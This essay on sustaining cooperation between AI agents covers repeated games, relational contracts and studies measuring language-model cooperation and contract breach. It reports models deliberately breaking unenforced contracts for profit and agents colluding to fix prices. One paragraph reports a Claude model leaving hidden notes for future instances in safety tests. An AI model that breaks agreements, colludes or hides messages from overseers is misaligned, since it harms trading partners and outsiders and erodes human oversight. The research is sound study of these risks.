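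Verification alone would not solve the problem of shifting power. In the example, a truthful arbitrator would report that the rising party will stop sharing once it is stronger. The report helps only if the rising party can irreversibly change itself so that it will keep sharing. If the arbitrator could also punish, it would be the external enforcer that the parties lacked, but they would then depend on whoever controlled it. One commenter asked whether this would create a singleton, a single system in charge of everything.

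The essay also considers alternatives to a central arbitrator. Systems that trust each other for different reasons could form chains of trust. If A and B share much of their design, and B and C have a long history together, B could vouch for A and C to each other. Whether enough of these links exist would depend largely on how the systems came about. B would also gain the kind of influence that the large client has over the arbitration platform, since A and C could not deal with each other without B.

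Simple automatic devices avoid the difficulty of working out what another system is thinking. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear response with little human involvement. Such a device is easy to understand but can't handle complicated agreements, and it may react to the wrong event, just as nuclear warning systems have mistaken unusual weather for an attack. A capable system could also arrange the device's surroundings so that it never goes off.

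These devices are better suited to threats than to trade. According to the essay, methods that need cooperation, such as examination by an arbitrator, are probably better suited to trade. A party that hopes to benefit from a promise has a reason to help verify it, while the target of a threat has strong reason not to.

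## Cooperation sustained by the prospect of future dealings

Even when no outsider can enforce an agreement, two parties may keep it because they expect to deal with each other again. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it out of self-interest. The more a party could gain by cheating now, the more it must value future dealings for the agreement to hold.

### How long the relationship has to last

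Suppose the grocery chain and the food producer exchange forecasts every week, and after each exchange there is a chance *δ* of another. Each agent sends careful forecasts until either of them sends a careless one, and from then on both send only careless ones.

An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − *δ*). An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later week, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

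2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. With an 80 per cent chance of another week, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. The threat is also one that each agent would carry out on its own, since a careless forecast is the best reply to a careless one. The two might still agree to forgive each other, but the one-week punishment described earlier, which survives such talks, needs almost the same patience.

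A one-half chance of another exchange after each one means only two exchanges on average, so the relationship can be short. But the agents must not know which exchange is the last. If they knew there would be exactly ten, both would defect in the tenth, because nothing follows it. Neither would then have anything to lose by defecting in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first.

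Impatience has the same effect as a high chance that the dealings will end. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another week but the chain values next week's profit at only 0.6 of this week's, the product is 0.48 and the chain defects.

Slow discovery also weakens the threat. If the producer needs *D* weeks to find out that the forecasts are careless, the chain can collect 3 in each of those weeks, and the condition becomes *δ*^*D* ≥ 1/2. At *δ* = 0.8, cooperation can be sustained with a delay of three weeks (*δ*^*D* ≈ 0.51) but not four (0.41).

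### Promises that only the parties can judge

A relational contract is a self-enforcing agreement that the parties keep because they value continuing to deal with each other. It can include promises to pay money. Suppose the chain orders a market report from the research company every month. A careful report costs the company 2 and is worth 5 to the chain, while a careless one costs nothing and is worth nothing. The chain promises a bonus for each careful report, but no court could tell which reports are careful.

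Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, analysed how large such a bonus can be. If *S* is what the two firms together gain each month from the relationship and *A* is what they could gain in total without it, the bonus *B* is credible only if

*B* ≤ *δ*(*S* − *A*)/(1 − *δ*).

The right-hand side is the present value of what the firms would lose by parting. Here *S* is 5 − 2 = 3. If *A* is zero and *δ* is 0.8, the limit is 12. The company needs a bonus of at least 2 to cover the cost of careful work, so the arrangement holds easily. It would fail if *δ* were below 0.4, because the chain would then gain more by withholding the bonus of 2 than by keeping the supplier.

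The formula uses the joint gain because the firms can adjust the fixed part of the pay to decide who has more to lose. If the company received the whole gain, the chain would lose nothing by ending the relationship, so it would not pay a bonus. It could instead pay 5 in advance each month, and the company would work carefully to avoid losing its monthly gain of 3.

A relationship can thus govern quality that a contract cannot. The chain's managers can recognise a poor report, and they need no arbitrator's permission to withhold a bonus. They could also call a good report poor to save 2, but the company would know the report was good and stop working for them. The arrangement depends on both firms judging the report roughly the same way. If they honestly disagree, each will think the other has cheated.

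The bonus must be larger when effort is hidden. If the chain notices careless work only half the time, slacking costs the company half the bonus on average, so the bonus has to be 4 instead of 2. The firms then need a *δ* of at least 0.57. Miller and colleagues give the general form of this condition, which multiplies the future loss by the chance of detection.

Levin also found that when effort is hidden, the best relational contract has just two levels of pay. A firm can credibly promise only a limited range of pay, so it does best to pay the top of that range for results that suggest effort and the bottom for all others. When the firm instead can't see how hard the work is for the worker, it may be best to settle for the same effort whether the work is easy or hard that month, although this gives up some of the possible gain.

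Good alternatives reduce what the parties can credibly promise each other. If the two firms could together gain 2.5 a month by dealing with others, only 0.5 a month depends on their relationship, and at *δ* = 0.8 the largest credible bonus is exactly 2. With any better alternative, the credible bonus would be too small to sustain careful work. A marketplace where agents can replace a supplier in seconds makes it easier to leave a bad one, but it also reduces what the parties can credibly promise.

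Enforcers such as the arbitration platform also depend on this kind of incentive. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* remarks that all enforcement is, at some level, self-enforcement.

### How manufacturers dealt with each other

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) reported how firms used such understandings. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms.

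The difference between law and practice was clearest when buyers cancelled orders. By law, a buyer who cancelled owed the seller its expenses so far plus the profit it would have made. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. A paper salesman said you can't ask a customer to take paper he has no use for.

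Many deals were not binding. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that in 60 to 75 per cent of them it had not agreed terms with the customer or had not formed a contract. The packaging carried the customer's design, so the manufacturer could not resell it. Seven people said their firms regularly agreed to supply whatever quantity a customer needed, and none of them minded that Wisconsin courts probably would not enforce this type of contract. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers whom Macaulay asked about disputes had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

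Sellers wanted repeat orders. Some buyers sent report cards on a seller's performance to its top managers, and purchasing agents gossiped with one another about bad suppliers. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for up to 25 years, and a salesman who had to face an angry customer put pressure on his own factory.

Firms took more care with contracts when a single deal put a lot at risk. Makers of special industrial machines, who had to commit much of their capital to each order, negotiated complete contracts. More than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. This fits Levin's formula, since the prospect of future orders can't secure a promise worth more than those orders combined.

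Macaulay's evidence does not show that relationships can replace courts altogether. He noted that a firm's legal position could influence a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it. Most of the products were easy to test, so buyers and sellers seldom had to argue about matters of judgment, as they might if they were trading a market report. He warned that his sample could be considerably biased. He later wrote in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course* that many other studies of manufacturers and suppliers largely supported his article, and that Matthew Braham's critical reassessment of 2000 had misunderstood its argument.

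### Too many possible agreements

The prospect of future dealings makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each agent expects the other to defect every week, each does best by defecting, however long the relationship lasts.

Unfair arrangements can last too. Suppose the chain sends a careless forecast every fourth week and the producer has to answer with a careful one. If either departs from this pattern, cooperation ends for good. Over each four-week cycle, the chain averages 2.25 a week and the producer 1.5. At *δ* = 0.8, the producer does better by accepting this than by defecting, even in the week when it gets nothing.

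Agents therefore need some way to settle on a good pattern, and the first round matters a lot. Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval, which compares ways to support cooperation between language models, found that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, even when they would meet the same partners again. Their partners then had little reason to begin cooperating.

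### New partners every round

Cooperation fell sharply when the models in CoopEval had to change partners. The table gives the average score for each game, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation.

| Game | Same partners | New partners, with their own records | New partners, with earlier partners' records too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
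| Public goods game | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing partners, because the models were also shown different records. Models with fixed partners saw only their own shared history, not a stranger's past dealings with others.

In theory, the fuller record should help agents tell cheating from punishment. An agent that defected last week may have cheated an honest partner or punished a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues' proof uses a rule that separates the two. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. To apply the rule, an agent has to know the standing of its partner's earlier partners, which depends on whom they had met, and so on back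 to the start. Without that information, others may mistake punishment for cheating.

The models did not follow such a rule. Under reputation, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a model gained little from a good record. In 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, the models' written reasoning mentioned the uncertainty about other players described earlier. The reasoning occasionally mentioned reciprocity (an intention to return good or bad treatment) when partners stayed the same, but not when they changed.

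In the prisoner's dilemma, a higher chance of another round also did not raise the models' average payoff. As the chance rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 with new partners and the simpler record, and hardly changed with a fixed partner (1.86 and 1.84). Cooperation can be an equilibrium at both probabilities, since both exceed one half, but a longer expected future should not make it less attractive. The models evidently did not weigh future rounds as the formula prescribes.

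### Mistakes, retaliation and repair

The threat of permanent withdrawal works badly if the agents sometimes misread each other. In an earlier example, a careful forecast was badly wrong in 20 per cent of weeks by chance. If each firm treats every badly wrong forecast as a defection, there is a 36 per cent chance each week that at least one of them will withdraw. Cooperation then lasts 2.8 weeks on average, even though neither firm has cheated.

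A milder strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. After one mistake, two agents that follow it take turns defecting, so each averages a payoff of 1.5 per round instead of 2 until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

Forgiving some defections breaks the cycle of retaliation, but forgiving too many invites cheating. Suppose an agent forgives each defection with probability *q* and otherwise defects in return. Its partner gains 1 by defecting now and lowers the chance of cooperation next week by 1 − *q*. That cooperation is worth 2 to the partner, so it gains nothing overall by cheating if 2*δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1. The agent can therefore safely forgive up to three defections in eight at *δ* = 0.8, but none at *δ* = 0.5.

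Language models may be less forgiving when they can see more of the past. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or more.

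Some of the declines were steep. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions when shown two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when shown 80. CoopEval found no such effect with fixed partners, but it varied the number of past rounds shown only from two to four.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional stray defection provokes retaliation, and that further defection becomes more likely because both stay in the visible record. To test this, they replaced the record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the record's content mattered, not only its length. Cooperation often declined less when the models answered without reasoning first.

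The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 14.7 and 79.3 percentage points in the four games, three of which were not in the training data. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Near-total cooperation between copies of one model also doesn't show that cooperation would continue with a partner that cheats on purpose.

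In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied how models try to repair a relationship. They told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate. The table shows what happened when one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

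| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Injured partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the offender would cooperate, though the injured partner often defected. This resembles a punishment in which the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects. The experiment ended after one choice, so it cannot show whether the partner would have gone back to cooperating.

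Mistral's apologies were a much less reliable sign that it would cooperate. After both copies had defected, it cooperated in about 49 per cent of cases when it apologised and 94 per cent when it did not. It also apologised after being cheated. In all 30 such trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected.

The models chose when to apologise, so these figures do not show that apologies caused the cooperation. The researchers had also assigned the earlier defections and did not present them as accidents. An agent that wants to repair a misunderstanding must also convince its partner that there was one.

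Compensation can help with that problem. In the forecast example, a sender that repays the 2 its careless forecast cost the receiver ends up with 1, rather than the 2 from mutual cooperation. A firm that has made a mistake can accept this loss to save the relationship, but a firm that cheats regularly would lose money every time. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let the models add compensation to their apologies. After one-sided defection, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not for Claude or Mistral.

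### Agents that exist for one task

Many AI agents stop running once they finish a task. If a firm starts a new agent every week to trade with another firm, and tells it to maximise that week's profit, the agent has no stake in later exchanges and will defect however long the two firms go on trading. An agent that can escape its record by changing its name has much the same incentive to defect.

The firms can restore the incentive because they outlast their agents. The chain would have to give each new agent the record of past exchanges and tell it to value the chain's profits in later weeks. The repeated game would then be between the two firms. The producer would also need to know that the chain's agents work this way, because it has no reason to reward good conduct if it expects the next agent not to remember or reciprocate.

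Agents may sometimes shape this memory themselves rather than leave it to their principals. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent could gain an advantage by choosing not to record something, or by leaving messages for later copies of itself. In Anthropic's safety tests, a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. Hadfield and Koh consider games in which players can shape their own memories an important and understudied problem.

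Model providers are also long-lived, and one provider's model may act for thousands of principals. If trading partners could recognise the model and avoided it after bad experiences, the provider would have a reason to train it to keep promises. But this incentive is probably weaker than a firm's incentive to keep its own promises. A single broken promise does the provider very little harm, and some customers may prefer a model that cheats when it can get away with it.

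Frequent trading does less to sustain cooperation when defection takes a long time to detect. Two agents that trade every hour need little patience if each can detect defection before the next exchange and respond then. But if it takes a 30-day month to discover that a forecast was careless, an agent can defect 720 times before its partner reacts. Cooperation then depends on how much their firms value dealings after that month, which trading more often does not change.

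## The skills and dispositions agents still need

When two agents know they are trading for the last time, neither has future dealings to protect. If no enforcer can act either, whether they keep their word depends on how their developers and principals have shaped them. Enforcement leaves similar but smaller gaps in longer relationships, and each gap requires a different skill or disposition from the agents.

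An agent can fail to keep an agreement because it lacks either the skill or the disposition to do so. Suppose a caterer's agent delivers too little food. It may have forgotten that some ingredients would spoil, which shows a lack of skill. Or it may have noticed that the customer had already paid and decided to save money, in which case it had the skill but not the disposition to keep its promise. Better planning would fix the first problem but could make the second worse.

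| Where enforcement fails | What an agent has to be able to do | What it has to be disposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| The contract has a gap | Work out what both sides would have agreed | Act on that, even if the wording allows something more profitable |
| Nobody can prove how good the work is | Tell good work from poor, including its own | Work carefully and admit its own faults |
| The parties can rewrite the terms | Notice that a term no longer fits and find a better one | Share the benefit of a change, and not use it to escape a penalty |
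| Partners can leave or change names | Judge a stranger from an incomplete or doctored record | Refuse partners who cheat others, even if they offer a good deal |
| Nobody can enforce the promise | Promise only what it can deliver, and plan ahead | Keep the promise when breaking it pays |
| One party is too strong to punish | Foresee what the weaker side could lose | Hold back when it could take more |

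Good conduct alone does not show that an agent has the right disposition. In CT-Bench, the board game in which agents traded chips, the stronger players often settled for equal terms, perhaps only because they failed to spot a better deal. If so, a more skilful model might settle for equal terms less often.

Bad results are just as ambiguous, because an agent may fail to cooperate out of unwillingness or incompetence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping another, and found both problems in the models' private reasoning. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever expressed an intention to withhold help, but it did badly because it was not competent at the task.

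### A catering contract without an enforcer

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested skills and dispositions together in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their simulation, ContractSim, two agents negotiate a supply contract and then carry it out with nobody to enforce it.

The customer has 200 dollars and wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. The supplier makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The contract runs for 11 weeks, with a payment in each odd week and a delivery in each even week. It must state the price of each dish, the contents of each delivery and the amount of each payment, and the agents can add any other terms. After signing, they cannot talk, renegotiate or get refunds.

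The simulation has six versions. In the most uncertain ones, ingredient prices change at random, as little as half of an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the supplier knows how large these risks are.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles against every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated three times in each of the six versions, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. The researchers calculated what each contract would be worth to each side if both kept it. In the four versions with little or no randomness, all nine pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. Seven pairings did so in one of the two highly uncertain versions, and three did in the other, where the dishes were worth less to the customer and the supplier had less cash. Across all versions, 15.1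 per cent of contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal.

Models had difficulty mostly as suppliers. Between 69.0 and 88.7 per cent of the proposals they made in that role were feasible, compared with 96.5 to 99.3 per cent of those they made as customers. In both roles, models also often accepted a contract after passing over a better one.

A simple bargaining program did better. It starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets it. Although the program has access only to its own side's private information, it reached mutually beneficial contracts even in the highly uncertain versions. Hidden information therefore did not make the models' failures in those versions unavoidable.

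The models also left avoidable gaps in their contracts. A contract could, for example, carry a missed delivery forward to the next round or reduce the next payment. The researchers calculated that such clauses would allow more valuable contracts with the same chance of fulfilment, but the models rarely wrote any. When a prompt advised them to consider such clauses, they added some, but the contracts covered events little more completely and suppliers were little more likely to fulfil them. This suggests that models can know a contract needs a clause for bad luck and still struggle to write a useful one.

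### Who broke the contract, and why

To test performance separately, the researchers generated 180 contracts and had each model carry them out in both roles. The model's counterpart was one of three computer programs. One always keeps the contract, another keeps it until its counterpart breaks it, and the third never performs. Including games between the programs, there were 4,860 games.

The next table covers games against the program that keeps the contract until the other side breaks it. A breach is unprovoked if the agent breaks the contract when its partner has kept it. The "program" rows show the same program's results when it played in the model's place.

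| Role | Agent | Games with an unprovoked breach | Share of classified breaches judged deliberate | Average payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 347.1 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 355.8 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 366.1 |
| Customer | Program | 0% | – | 343.8 |
| Supplier | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 53.9 |
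| Supplier | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 40.7 |
| Supplier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| Supplier | Program | 2.8% | – | 49.0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until it had received all the food, then withheld the last instalment. Its compliance rate of 83 per cent matches paying five instalments out of six. No payment schedule removes the incentive to defect at the end. If a payment is due in week 11, after the last delivery, the customer gains by withholding it, and if none is due then, the supplier gains by skipping that delivery.

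Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning to judge which breaches were deliberate. The percentages are rough because it did this in a single pass and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer had no usable reasoning. For customers, the conclusion hardly depends on the percentages, because paying an agreed sum takes no skill.

Suppliers have to plan, so it matters more in their case whether a breach was deliberate. About two thirds of Gemini's breaches as supplier were planning failures, in which it meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash. Gemini broke the contract on purpose in about 4 per cent of its games, compared with about 37 per cent for Claude. In one game, Claude made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients, then stopped to avoid the loss. The overall breach rate would suggest that Claude was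 the less reliable supplier, but not that Gemini needed better planning and Claude a different attitude to promises.

In the uncertain versions, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55 per cent chance, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain most of the breaches.

The instructions probably matter a great deal. The researchers told each model to perform the contract so as to maximise its own payoff, and the game had no penalties. Under those conditions, a purely self-interested player would keep the last instalment. The experiment therefore shows how models behave when a principal asks for the most profit without mentioning honesty.

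In further games, the researchers added one of two sentences to the prompt, telling the model either to avoid unilateral violations and plan ahead, or that it was in a repeated game and could lose future contracts with the same partner. Both sentences greatly reduced unprovoked breaches, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. Each game actually stood alone, so the second sentence worked only because the models treated it as true. Advice only to plan ahead and consider several outcomes made no significant difference.

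Compliance was expensive for suppliers. With both sentences in the prompt, customers' payoffs fell towards the program's, as expected if their extra earnings had come from breaches. Suppliers' payoffs fell well below the program's, even though the program kept nearly every contract as a supplier and still earned 49 dollars. The instructions changed what these models tried to do, but not how well they managed their stocks.

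The wording of the scenario also affected breach rates. Sajja and colleagues presented one highly uncertain version as a contract for hotel cleaning and as one for AI computing, with larger sums but the same structure. Averaged over both roles and all three opponents, Claude's rate of unprovoked breach was 32 per cent in catering, 44 per cent in hotel cleaning and 57 per cent in AI computing. Gemini's stayed between 23 and 27 per cent. A model that keeps its promises in one trade may therefore not keep them in another.

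### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that reason at length before answering with similar models that do not. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma.

| Model without reasoning | Cooperated | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperated |
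|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same, with extended thinking | 96 |

GPT-4o and o1 also played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and shared in what the others contributed. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 averaged 740. The reasoning model, o1, was also less likely to pay to punish somebody who had treated a third player badly, doing so in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

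A reasoning model and its counterpart may also differ in their training, which weakens the comparison between models. Claude is the exception, and the effect of reasoning was small for Claude. Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, and its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the content of the steps may partly explain the drop.

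Later results make reasoning look less decisive. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas played only once. The developer explained more of the variation between models than size, reasoning ability or generation. The models differed much less in skills such as coordinating with a partner and thinking several steps ahead.

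How often a developer's models cooperate can also change greatly from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 per cent of cases. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A principal who upgrades an agent may get one that treats its partners quite differently.

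The last round of a repeated game separates agents that keep cooperating from those that cooperate only for later benefit. When the models knew there would be ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 per cent until the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. Affonso notes that this could reflect a commitment to cooperation or a failure to apply the usual reasoning about last rounds. Customers in ContractSim faced a similar choice over the last instalment, and Claude again defected least. As a supplier, however, Claude broke more contracts than either of the other models, so its conduct as a customer was a poor guide to its general conduct.

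Some older models may have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without understanding it. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on both the prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost every time in the harmony game, but in the prisoner's dilemma they responded strongly to the partner's reputation and strategy. The older models distinguished less clearly between the two games. High cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore come from confusion as well as goodwill.

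Models that answer without reasoning can also be too erratic for a partner to rely on, even if they cooperate often on average. In one of Liu and colleagues' four dilemmas, Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 0.7 per cent of decisions when it was shown two past rounds, 99.3 per cent when it was shown three and none when it was shown five.

### How much weight models give to others

Huang and colleagues, who argue that mechanisms are not enough, tried to measure dispositions directly. They assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest value of

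own payoff + *λ* × everyone's total payoff.

A selfish agent has a *λ* of zero, and a prosocial agent has a positive *λ*. In the forecast example, sending a careful forecast lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the total payoff by 1, so an agent sends one if its *λ* is above 1. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, an agent with a *λ* of 1 values the other firm's gains half as much as its own.

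The researchers estimated *λ* from each model's choices in 30 two-action scenarios, without a contract or any instruction to be selfish or prosocial.

| Model | Estimated *λ* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10.00 |

Four of the five models therefore behaved almost as if other players' payoffs did not matter. GPT-4o behaved as if it valued them at least four fifths as much as its own, but the data put almost no upper limit on the true figure. The method infers motives from choices, so it cannot distinguish concern for others from a habit of cooperating or a failure to see that defecting would earn more.

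A model with a *λ* near zero may still keep its word, because the estimates measure only how much it cares about its partner's payoff, and keeping a promise is a different disposition. In the hidden-effort experiment, the same five models usually reached the best joint outcome once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one.

### Whether agents have to be prosocial

Huang and colleagues hold that agents still need cooperative dispositions because contracts will always leave something out. In an earlier example, the producer could send a forecast for either fresh or frozen food, and the contract could not specify which kind the chain needed. If both forecasts have the same price, but the more useful one costs the producer 1 more and is worth 2 more to the chain, a selfish agent sends the cheaper one. An agent with a *λ* above 1 sends the useful one, which removes the loss without a better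 contract.

More generally, if every agent gives enough weight to the total payoff and can tell which situation it is in, the best combination of actions is provably an equilibrium. The second condition requires skill, because an agent that means well but cannot tell which forecast the chain needs may still send the wrong one.

The weight needed depends on the case. In the hidden-effort example, where all payoffs are multiplied by 12, slacking raises an agent's payoff by 2 and lowers its partner's by 3, so *λ* has to be above 2. Huang and colleagues suggest that designers calculate the minimum for each kind of interaction. They also accept that maximising a total can be unfair to individuals. Their experiments avoid this problem because the best total there is also an equal split.

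Tewolde, writing about CoopEval, starts from the opposite position. Prosocial prompts and moral training can help when companies choose to use them, but the designer of an open platform does not control who joins. The designer cannot assume that every agent has received the same moral instruction, or that an agent told to sacrifice payoff will still do so under stronger pressure to earn more. On this view, the platform should make cooperation in each agent's interest, whatever its goals.

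The forecast example shows how serious the second worry is. Suppose a share *p* of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random. A cooperator earns 2*p* on average and a defector earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. The defector earns 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so principals who copy the most profitable agents will end up with defectors. Learning more about its partner will not help an agent with a high *λ* protect its principal. Even if it knows the partner will defect, it cooperates because that gives the pair a total of 3 instead of 2, and its principal gets nothing.

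Huang and colleagues propose that agents verify one another before cooperating, to protect prosocial agents from exploitation. An agent might inspect another's code or check that its prompt contains a prosocial instruction, and would then cooperate only with agents that pass. This conditional cooperation can reverse the result above. If the test is perfect, a conditional cooperator earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, while a defector earns 1.

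An imperfect test may not be good enough. If every cooperator passes and a defector slips through with probability *r*, conditional cooperators earn more only if *r* is below *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that are cooperative. The test has to catch more than two thirds of defectors when half of all agents are cooperative, and about 91 per cent when one in ten is. It therefore has to be most accurate where cooperative agents are rare, which is where they most need protection. A prompt is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave, since its owner can change the prompt after the inspection and the model may not follow it.

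Agents can instead judge their partners by their behavior, and reasoning seems to help with this. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often defect because they calculate the payoff of a single turn, but that they also adapt to their partners. They ended up close to mutual defection against an extortionate strategy, which cooperates just often enough to profit from the other player's cooperation, and close to mutual cooperation against a generous one. Models without such reasoning adapted much less, and one Llama model tended to cooperate as much or more after a betrayal. Reasoning can thus protect an agent from exploitation in a longer game, even though it lowers cooperation in a single one.

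ContractSim's third program, which never performs, tested this kind of self-protection. As a supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at once and lost nothing, while Gemini lost an average of 11.4 dollars and Claude 19.6 before stopping. Claude was also the supplier most likely to cheat an honest customer, so being easy to exploit evidently does not make an agent trustworthy.

The two positions are partly advice for different people. A company that chooses its own agent can make it prosocial, and may want to if its partners can recognise that it is. A platform that admits strangers has to plan for agents that aren't prosocial. Each position still depends on the other's tools, because prosocial agents need a reliable way to recognise each other, and a platform's rules will leave some matters to the agents' discretion.

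Making agents care more about others can also harm outsiders. If two food producers' agents each give weight to the other's profit but none to the grocery chain's, they will find it easier to fix prices. Tewolde warns that agents may collude in ways that harm other people, so anyone who measures cooperation should ask who benefits and who is harmed. A prosocial agent therefore needs a way to decide whose welfare counts.

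### Loyalty to the principal

An agent that gives weight to the other side's payoff does so at its principal's expense. A firm that sends an agent to negotiate a purchase does not expect it to accept a higher price to benefit the seller.

Keeping promises conflicts with loyalty much less. Sajja and colleagues define their conditional program as one that does the best it can for its own side within the contract and stops complying once it sees the other side break it. The program gives no weight to the partner's welfare. In the customer's role, the three models earned between 1 and 6.5 per cent more than the program, so honesty would have cost a customer roughly that much in these games. A principal may recover more than that if others are willing to sign contracts with an agent they expect to keep them. A principal that is liable for its agent's breaches has a further reason to want few of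 them.

An agent can apparently bargain hard and still cooperate afterwards. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less when they bargained with other models. A developer could therefore aim for an agent that negotiates hard and then keeps its agreements. Such an agent would still need guidance on what to do in situations its agreements do not cover.

### Learning to fill gaps from shared norms

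Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms of the community around them. In an example they take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not depend on the vase. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around it.

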